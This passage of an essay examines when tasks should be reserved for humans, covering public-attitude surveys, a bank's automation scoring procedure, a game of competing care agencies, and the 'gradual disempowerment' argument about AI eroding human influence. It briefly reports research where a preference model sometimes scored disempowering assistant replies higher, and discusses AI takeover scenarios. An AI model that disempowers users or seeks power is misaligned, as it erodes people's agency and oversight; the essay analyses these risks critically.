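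Moral limits on automation exist where people believe a human *ought* to do the task. Susskind thinks these limits last only if the reason for them has nothing to do with results. Someone who prefers human judges because they explain their decisions better has no objection to a machine that explains its decisions better than they do. The objection can survive if it doesn't depend on results, but it becomes harder to live with as the machine's advantage grows.

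Susskind's list understandably leaves out how hard it is to reverse a loss, since he is describing a world in which machines are already better at everything. This difficulty matters most before machines reach that point, while nobody is sure how far to trust them.

### Where the public draws the line

Simon Friis and James Riley measured how much of the public's resistance to automation depends on AI's performance and cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes their survey of 2,357 American adults, who each rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations. Respondents first considered AI's abilities at the time, then imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that a majority supported automating rose from 30% to 58%.

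About 12% of occupations stayed off limits however good the AI was. On a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7, automating clergy and childcare workers scored 5.9, family therapists and administrative judges 5.6, and athletes 5.5, compared with 2.2 for file clerks. People may have different reasons for these scores. Replacing sprinters with machines would make racing a different sport, even though spectators aren't owed human sprinters. With judges, the objection is more plausibly that people are entitled to have a human decide their case.

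The ranking is approximate, since each occupation received only about 25 ratings. People also rated whole occupations rather than individual tasks, although a priest both does accounts and hears confessions. Some may have been unable to imagine AI "outperforming" a priest because they think being a person is part of the job.

Even so, the design is better than asking people whether they object on principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, used statements like the claim that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It acknowledges that such statements are poorly suited to detecting objections that depend on results, and that detecting these would require questions that vary the expected performance.

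People may also accept AI in one part of a morally sensitive job and reject it in another. In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found more support for AI that checks whether others comply with moral rules than for AI that makes the moral decisions. Of the people asked about checking, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about deciding. The home-care agency could use software to look for assessors who treat similar applicants differently, while leaving the decisions to the assessors.

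A government that reserved jobs for people based only on public opinion would protect some people much more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations facing the most resistance to AI tend to pay better and employ a disproportionate share of white workers and women. Cashiers would get no protection, since the public is already willing to automate their jobs.

### What repugnance can show

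Repugnance towards AI predicts fairly well how much people use it. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from psychologist Michael Inzlicht's research group in Toronto, reports that between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers suggesting that better consequences would not change their minds. The researchers later invited participants back, some after 573 days, for a task in which AI could help them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralising it.

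In Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht concludes that moralisation makes a person ignore evidence and treat an empirical question as settled. The results don't establish that. Someone who opposes slavery won't reconsider on hearing that it raises cotton production, but she isn't ignoring evidence, because her objection was never about output. Refusing a useful tool to one's own disadvantage is also normal for someone acting on a principle.

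But people can be just as firm about a prejudice. Avent's *What is repugnance and why does it matter?* includes gay marriage among the arrangements that outsiders have found repugnant even when it didn't affect them. The firmness of an objection therefore doesn't show whether it is right. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who worked on the preprint, accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable. She asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people moralise.

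In the preprint, people's attitudes to quite different uses of AI were correlated, as if they expressed a single general attitude, and those who saw AI as a moral issue usually defended their view with practical arguments. If someone objects as much to AI that draws pictures as to AI that gives legal advice, that objection does little to help decide which tasks to reserve for people.

This is compatible with the large differences that Friis and Riley found between occupations, because people who differ in how much they dislike AI overall may still broadly agree on which uses are worse. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, had 589 Americans judge samples from a list of 100 uses, and differences between the uses accounted for 37% of the variation in their ratings. The researchers could predict a use's average acceptability very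 accurately from how many people thought it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability.

Most of those qualities are reasons that others can check. An agency can find out whether its software makes dangerous mistakes and whether anyone is accountable for them. "Unnatural" is a much weaker reason, since it applies equally to glasses. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it. These people may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, but they may also have been more favourable to AI from the start, or have got used to a loss.

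How much weight to give people's repugnance at automating a task depends on the reason for reserving it. If the point of a visit is human company, the client's own feelings matter a great deal, because a device that repels her isn't giving her company. Her neighbours' disgust matters much less. Where an applicant might have a claim to a human hearing, widespread repugnance is a reason to look for an argument supporting that claim, but it doesn't establish the claim. If the reason is the time an agency would need to train new assessors, repugnance reported in surveys should count for little, because respondents have no special knowledge of how long that would take.

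### A bank's test for automation

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring procedure for choosing which roles an organisation should keep for people. The procedure was developed at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander but is not the bank's official policy. It scores each role from 0 to 1 on four risks that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. The role has to pass five gates in order, and stops at the first one it fails.

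| Step | What it measures | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Gate 2 | Loss of know-how that people can't fully write down | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Gate 3 | Loss of the ability to cope when systems fail | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Gate 4 | Exposure to rules on human oversight | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
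| Gate 5 | Loss of trust and staff morale | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Composite check | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply this procedure to four hypothetical roles, each of which would cost half as much if automated. Invoice entry passes every gate. People stay in charge of responding to computer failures, which scores 0.82 at gate 3, and of reviewing major system designs, which scores 0.80 at gate 2. Coaching for managers scores 0.83 at gate 5, so AI may only assist the coach.

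The composite check is for roles with several moderate risks and no severe one. It gives weights of 0.30 to know-how, 0.25 to coping with failure, 0.30 to regulation and 0.15 to trust. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate, because 0.65 is below 0.70. Its composite score is:

(0.30 × 0.65) + (0.25 × 0.65) + (0.30 × 0.65) + (0.15 × 0.65) = 0.65

The weights add up to 1, so four scores of 0.65 give a weighted average of 0.65. This is above the limit of 0.60, so the role fails and a person has to supervise the AI.

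A company could still automate a process piece by piece, with each step looking safe. The procedure also calculates "automation debt", the minutes taken by tasks marked for full automation divided by the minutes taken by all tasks in the process. A result of 0.80 or more triggers a warning. If a loan application involves five equally long tasks and the bank fully automates all five, the debt is 1.00.

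The procedure is useful because it makes an organisation consider these risks before it commits to automating, while it still has the know-how it might lose, but the numbers are much less convincing.

The laboratory's own experts set the weights and thresholds by consensus, and the results of a check against past automation decisions are not yet available. The choice of weights matters. Suppose a role scores 0.69 each on know-how, trust and coping with failure, but only 0.10 on regulation because no law covers it. It narrowly passes three gates and its composite score is 0.51, so the procedure automates it. The composite check would protect the role only if its regulatory score were at least 0.39. A role can therefore lose protection mainly because legislators have not yet regulated it.

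One part of the formula appears to be backwards. A role gets a lower risk score at gate 3 if the people in it detect new kinds of threat, although those are the people an organisation would most miss. This ability lowers the score by about 0.17, so a role that would otherwise score 0.82 would score about 0.65 and pass.

The four examples don't test the procedure properly either, because they are simplified profiles that show how it behaves. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues report that the deciding threshold could be raised by at least 14% without changing the outcomes. But several inputs are personal judgments on a five-point scale, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same scores.

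The calculation counts dignity only indirectly, through trust and legal risk. Suppose the home-care agency used the bank's settings for its companionship visits, although Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that health care needs its own. Twenty carers make the visits in person, the role is publicly visible, clients expect a person, and the agency rates the effects on its reputation and staff morale at 3 out of 5. The score at gate 5 is 0.72, so the carers keep the visits. If clients later stop expecting a person, even if only because they have resigned themselves to a device, the score falls to 0.62 and the visits pass the gate.

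The warning about automation debt has a serious loophole, because one legally required human reviewer anywhere in the process cancels it. Suppose software takes over an agency's hour-long assessment and the law requires someone to spend 2.4 minutes approving the result. The debt is 60 ÷ 62.4, or 0.96, but no warning appears, even though such a reviewer may catch few errors. If the agency instead chose to have an assessor phone every applicant for ten minutes, the debt would be lower, at 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86, but the warning would appear because no law required the call. The paper itself cites research showing that procedural oversight doesn't guarantee meaningful control.

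Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that an organisation could adjust the settings to approve whatever saves money. They propose that someone sign for every change, which would help an auditor but wouldn't stop a determined manager. The procedure is more useful for identifying questions to ask before automating than for answering them.

### What reservation costs

If a task is reserved because people do it better than machines, that decision will and should change as machines improve, but a person's claim to a human hearing doesn't weaken as software gets more accurate. When the agency reserves a task, it should record why and what evidence would lead it to reconsider. Otherwise managers can cite an accuracy figure to drop a moral commitment, or staff can defend an outdated practice by calling it a moral commitment.

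Reserving a task for people can also deny others something cheaper or better. The economist Alvin Roth says in an interview with SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that he studies both what people find immoral and the consequences of those views. When an agency reserves a task, one consequence is that some people go without what automation could have provided.

Reserving a minimum amount of human contact can work better than reserving the whole task. Suppose the agency spends £2,000 a week on companionship visits at £20 each. That pays for a weekly visit to each of 100 clients, while 50 people on the waiting list get nothing. A companion device costs £4 a week per person. Banning the device leaves those 50 people alone. Replacing every visit with a device reaches all 150 people for £600, but nobody gets human company. The agency could instead give everyone a device and spend the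 remaining £1,400 on 70 visits, enough to see each person about once a fortnight. The original clients would lose about half their visits, but this is probably fairer than either extreme.

Without such a minimum, human attention may become something mostly richer people buy. The journalist Nellie Bowles raised this worry in a 2019 New York Times article, "Human Contact Is Now a Luxury Good". Machines can make many services cheaper, but an hour of a carer's company still takes an hour of her time, so it becomes expensive by comparison. A badly funded reservation can have the same effect. If the law required human carers but the state paid for too few of them, wealthy families would hire their own and everyone else would wait.

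Whether this is unjust depends on what people are paying for. Selling a poor family machine-made furniture doesn't wrong them. But if an applicant is entitled to a human hearing, charging her for it is unjust, just as it would be to charge a defendant for a judge. Companionship is harder to classify. A client who sees nobody all week lacks something important to a decent life, so the agency has good reason to guarantee some visits regardless of income and let people pay for more.

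A human role can also survive in name only. If a carer spends the visit reading out lines that the companion device sends to her earpiece, the client gets very little of her company. If an assessor has to refuse everyone below a certain score, hearing those applicants can't change the result. And if an agency keeps two assessors in case the software fails, but has them approve scores all day, both may lose the ability to carry out an assessment. A rule that reserves a task therefore has to specify what the person does. The carer needs time to talk without a script, the assessor needs the power to change the result after hearing the applicant, and the two assessors in reserve need to do some full assessments every month.

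## How competition undoes protective design

The home-care agency could design a humane service, believe in it, and still give it up because a rival offered a cheaper service. Longer visits, half an hour for reviewers to spend on each difficult file, and regular practice for assessors all cost money, and competitors may choose not to pay for them.

Suppose two agencies, Ash and Birch, compete for clients in the same town. Each can keep its companionship visits or replace them with a device. The table gives invented yearly profits, with Ash's listed first.

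| What the agencies do | Clients can't see the difference | Clients see it and pay 3 more for visits |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep visits | 6, 6 | 9, 9 |
| Ash keeps them, Birch automates | 2, 8 | 5, 8 |
| Ash automates, Birch keeps them | 8, 2 | 8, 5 |
| Both automate | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

The middle column shows that if Birch keeps its visits, Ash earns 8 by automating and 6 by keeping its own. If Birch automates, Ash earns 4 by automating and 2 by keeping its visits. Whatever Birch does, Ash earns more by automating, and the same is true for Birch. So both automate and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if neither had. An agency that automates alone can undercut its rival and win contracts, but once both have cut their prices, neither has an advantage.

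These figures cover only the agencies' profits. They leave out the savings to whoever pays for the care, which a council could spend on its waiting list, and the clients' loss of company. The game therefore explains why visits disappear, but not whether that is a bad result overall.

### What the result depends on

The trap depends partly on clients being unable to see what they are buying. In the right-hand column, they can see how much human company each agency provides and will pay extra for it. Ash then earns more by keeping visits than by automating: 9 rather than 8 if Birch keeps visits too, and 5 rather than 4 if Birch automates. Any premium above 2 would make keeping visits more profitable in both cases.

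A family choosing an agency can compare prices much more easily than visits. Often a council or insurer pays, rather than the person left alone all afternoon. A premium also protects only clients who can afford it, not people outside the sale, such as the neighbour in the argument from mutual need. Sometimes customers understand a protection and still don't want it, as when users leave an assistant that adds friction.

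An owner who cares about visits could keep them anyway. But she would earn 2 while her rival earned 8, and the rival could use the difference to buy her out.

The other important assumption is that no common rule binds the two agencies. They might still manage without one if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each keeps its visits as long as the other does, and automates for good if the other breaks ranks. Breaking ranks then earns 8 in the first year and 4 in every later year, compared with a steady 6. If an owner values each year's profit at a fraction *d* of the year before, she does at least as well by keeping the visits when:

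6 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 8 + 4*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

This simplifies to *d* ≥ ½, and most owners are more patient than that. Two old family firms might therefore keep their visits for a long time. But the arrangement is fragile, because a newcomer with no visits could undercut them both, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not be patient enough.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that short-termism and geopolitical rivalry push institutions to treat labour mainly as a cost, even though organisations need people's abilities to understand and repair their systems. If so, the lone automator gets some of its 8 by making later years worse. A manager may even have seen a warning about automation debt and automated anyway because the agency across town already had.

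### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns misuse or a sudden takeover by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, "gradual disempowerment", which does not require any AI system to seek power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.
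2. AI will do more and more of this work, and competition will push firms and governments to let it.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose influence. Votes and purchases count for less, and so does the quiet pressure that comes from being hard to replace.
4. Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to repair. People without economic weight find it harder to change the law, for example, and a culture that AI largely produces may persuade them not to try.
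5. The loss could become permanent, and in the worst case institutions might stop providing what people need to survive.

Making each AI system do what its operator wants wouldn't prevent this, since Ash's device does exactly what Ash wants.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Another paper titled *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, offers oil states as evidence for the first step. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and so has less reason to look after them. The paper overstates this by saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens receive substantial benefits from the state but have little say in how it is run, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

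Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is. Rich countries also support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. Citizens' economic usefulness is therefore only one reason institutions respond to them. Laws, elections and a sense of what people owe one another also matter, though nobody knows how long they would last if most citizens were economically unnecessary.

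### How fast could the need disappear?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Two of them had earlier argued that change would be slow in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

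This is a good reason to expect the change to take longer than AI's test scores suggest, and it fits the small share of work hours in which Americans use AI. It is weaker evidence about where the change leads, since electricity also spread slowly and hardly any factory now runs without it. Competition also gives firms a motive to remove whatever slows them down, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to find ways to speed up drug testing.

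Reorganising work to suit AI may itself push people out. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are currently too unreliable for a takeover, but that making them reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around them. The driverless taxi company Waymo began in suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads were new and the sunshine predictable. A care agency could similarly make conditions easier for a device by reducing each visit to a short list of questions it can ask. Carers would then have little left to do that the device couldn't, even if the device had hardly improved.

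### Who would lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that everyone would lose influence. It argues that people would still own the machines and so receive the income. Owners could pay AI systems to invest for them and to warn them if they were losing control. With so few leading companies and countries, the people in charge could probably coordinate. It therefore predicts that power would end up with a small elite. The notes put the chance of everyone losing power, despite technically well-aligned AI, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

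Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody needed her labour. They add that people can keep formal authority while losing real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. The example fits their argument poorly, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than through gradual, unnoticed change.

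The point about owners is a strong objection to the claim that *all* people would lose power. But a carer who owns no shares would have about the same influence over her town whether a few hundred billionaires ran the economy or nobody did.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but leaves out feedback that might slow or reverse it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and to today's strikes over AI. A uniform global decline also seems unlikely, because the European Union's worker protections may absorb the shock better than American institutions would.

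Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to conflict. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so if AI removes that need, workers lose their best means of resisting it. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve most early on, when the harm is still hard to prove.

People might also stop wanting to resist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point of the spiral because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as proof that this has already happened on a large scale, but the evidence is more mixed. When researchers altered what people saw on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election, political attitudes barely changed. Three months is short, though, and a client who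 has grown used to her companion device is unlikely to campaign for visits.

Permanence is the hardest part of the argument to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from disempowerment. People can rely heavily on automated systems and keep meaningful agency, as long as they can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements. By this standard, a town with no human carers has suffered a serious loss, but not a permanent one if its council could train and pay new carers within a few years. A slow process also leaves time to notice what is going wrong, but noticing may not be enough, since Ash and Birch can both see where they are heading.

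### What researchers have measured since

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the disempowerment paper, studied Claude conversations. Among those that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

They also tested a preference model, a program that scores an AI's replies during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. A company competing for users' approval could therefore make its assistant more disempowering without meaning to.

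Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A carer who signs AI-drafted notes without reading them finishes more visits than one who reads them. If the agency rewards her for it, her colleagues face the same choice as Ash and Birch. The suggestion is plausible, but the study measured individual conversations, so it can't show that people are losing influence over institutions. A more direct measure would track the share of a government's revenue that comes from wages, alongside how closely its policies follow what citizens want.

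Estimates of the danger vary widely. According to Wilbin's summary of a 2025 interview, David Duvenaud, who worked on both papers, puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. Neither that figure nor the much lower estimate in the Alignment Forum notes is based on a calculation that others could check.

### Rules for a whole sector

A rule that applies to both agencies can remove the incentive to automate. If the government charged each agency 3 for automating, Ash would earn 5 by automating alone, less than the 6 it earns when both keep their visits. If Birch automated, Ash would earn 1 by automating too and 2 by keeping its visits. A law requiring a minimum number of visits would have the same effect if inspectors could check compliance.

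Legislators have tried such rules in health care. California has set minimum numbers of nurses per patient in its hospitals since 2004, and in 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI. Such rules are easiest to enforce on services that people must receive in person, such as help with washing, because the provider has to be in the same place as the client. They are harder to enforce on software, because a company can move abroad or lose its customers to a foreign rival.

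Kapoor and colleagues warn that protecting existing arrangements can block improvements, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Skorburg reports that Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, so a rule that reserved driving for people would lead to more deaths. Guaranteeing a minimum number of visits is less likely to block improvements than banning devices.

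The tax paper proposes that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and do so before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But a government funded by token taxes would resemble one funded by oil. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud worries that people whose only income came from the state would become something like full-time activists, forced to keep lobbying for their share.

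Alaska has tried a small version of this. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and politicians have fought over its size ever since. The dividend has survived, which is encouraging, but its recipients also have jobs and pay other taxes.

### The Hollywood writers

Collective bargaining can also bind competitors, since a union can negotiate one set of terms with all of them. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) bargains with an alliance of the major American film and television studios. WGA members went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and 99% of those voting approved the resulting contract (Michigan Public, 2023).

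Under that contract, AI can't count as a writer, and studios can't use AI-written material to reduce a writer's credit. A studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it. Writers therefore largely decide for themselves whether to work with AI, which few other workers have achieved.

The next round was much calmer. The two sides reached a deal within weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and WGA (2026) announced that 90.38% of voters had approved it. The new contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. The WGA's summary describes these terms on AI and staffing:

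- The protections from 2023 remain.
- A company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system to create outputs.
- The guild can then request a discussion, including about payment for writers.
- More streaming and pay-television shows must employ two writers during production besides the person running the show.

A right to request a discussion is weak, because the company can listen and refuse. The staffing rule is stronger, and resembles a guaranteed minimum of visits for care clients. But it can't make a studio commission a show, and the guild says that a shrinking industry has reduced the number of jobs. Demands for AI protections also had to compete with other demands in the negotiations. Health care was a key focus, and the guild secured at least $321 million in extra contributions to the writers' health fund.

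The writers had advantages that most workers lack. Studios couldn't easily replace them in 2023, their union was already strong, and their employers negotiated together. Carers work alone in other people's homes, often for small firms that don't bargain collectively. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a negotiating body for adult social care, which may bring England closer to the Hollywood arrangement. Even then, clients would need their own representatives, because carers might reasonably give up longer visits in exchange for better pay.

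### Public money

Councils and insurers buy a lot of home care, so they can create the premium in the right-hand column themselves. A council could pay more for each hour of human company and check with clients that it took place. The trade union UNISON has promoted something similar since 2012. Dozens of councils have signed its Ethical Care Charter, agreeing to buy visits according to clients' needs, stop using 15-minute visits, and send the same carer wherever possible. The buyer needs enough money, and enough staff to check the service. A council short of both may sign the charter and keep paying rates that make it impossible to follow.

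Public money can also influence which machines companies invent. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people keep their bargaining power when AI augments their work, because they remain indispensable, and lose it when AI replaces them. This is close to the first step of the disempowerment argument. He thinks researchers, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to replace people. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) similarly criticises the AI field for measuring success by how well machines replicate people.

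In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing the employment of people and the ownership of machines more equally, since American tax law favours machines. They also proposed funding research on tools that complement workers, and setting up a centre of expertise in government to advise on which tools suit public schools and health care.

Equal taxation is the most practical of these because nobody has to predict what a tool will do. Funding augmentation requires someone to recognise it in advance, which is hard because the same software can augment one carer's work and automate another's. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that an AI assistant did help customer-support staff, who resolved about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. But an employer can use such a gain to help staff or to dismiss some of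 them.

An older attempt, the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, gave workers more control over the tools themselves. Nordic print unions and computer scientists designed newspaper layout software around printers' skills. The project influenced later design methods more than it influenced the software that newspapers bought. The two-firm game would predict roughly this result for a good tool with no common rule or committed buyer to support it.

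### Full-stack alignment

The most ambitious proposal is to change what institutions pursue. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aligning an AI system with its operator isn't enough if the operator's goals conflict with what people value. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. For example, Ash's device would have to serve its clients well, and so would the contracts and targets that reward Ash for using it.

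This requires a better record of what people value than purchases or clicks provide. A client who chooses the cheaper agency may still care about companionship. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing preferences and account for how people's choices affect one another. They suggest using these models in AI assistants, negotiations, markets and regulation.

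The closest thing to a trial is an earlier experiment in which some of the same researchers asked 500 Americans what values should guide ChatGPT's answers to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed participants about their reasons, and the participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% felt the process represented them well.

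That is a promising result for a survey method, but it doesn't show that an institution would act on the answers when doing so cost it money. Ash could learn exactly what its clients value and still lose them to Birch, so it would take a tax, a contract or a union agreement to make institutions act on what they learn. A thick model could also lead to value capture if nobody kept revising it.
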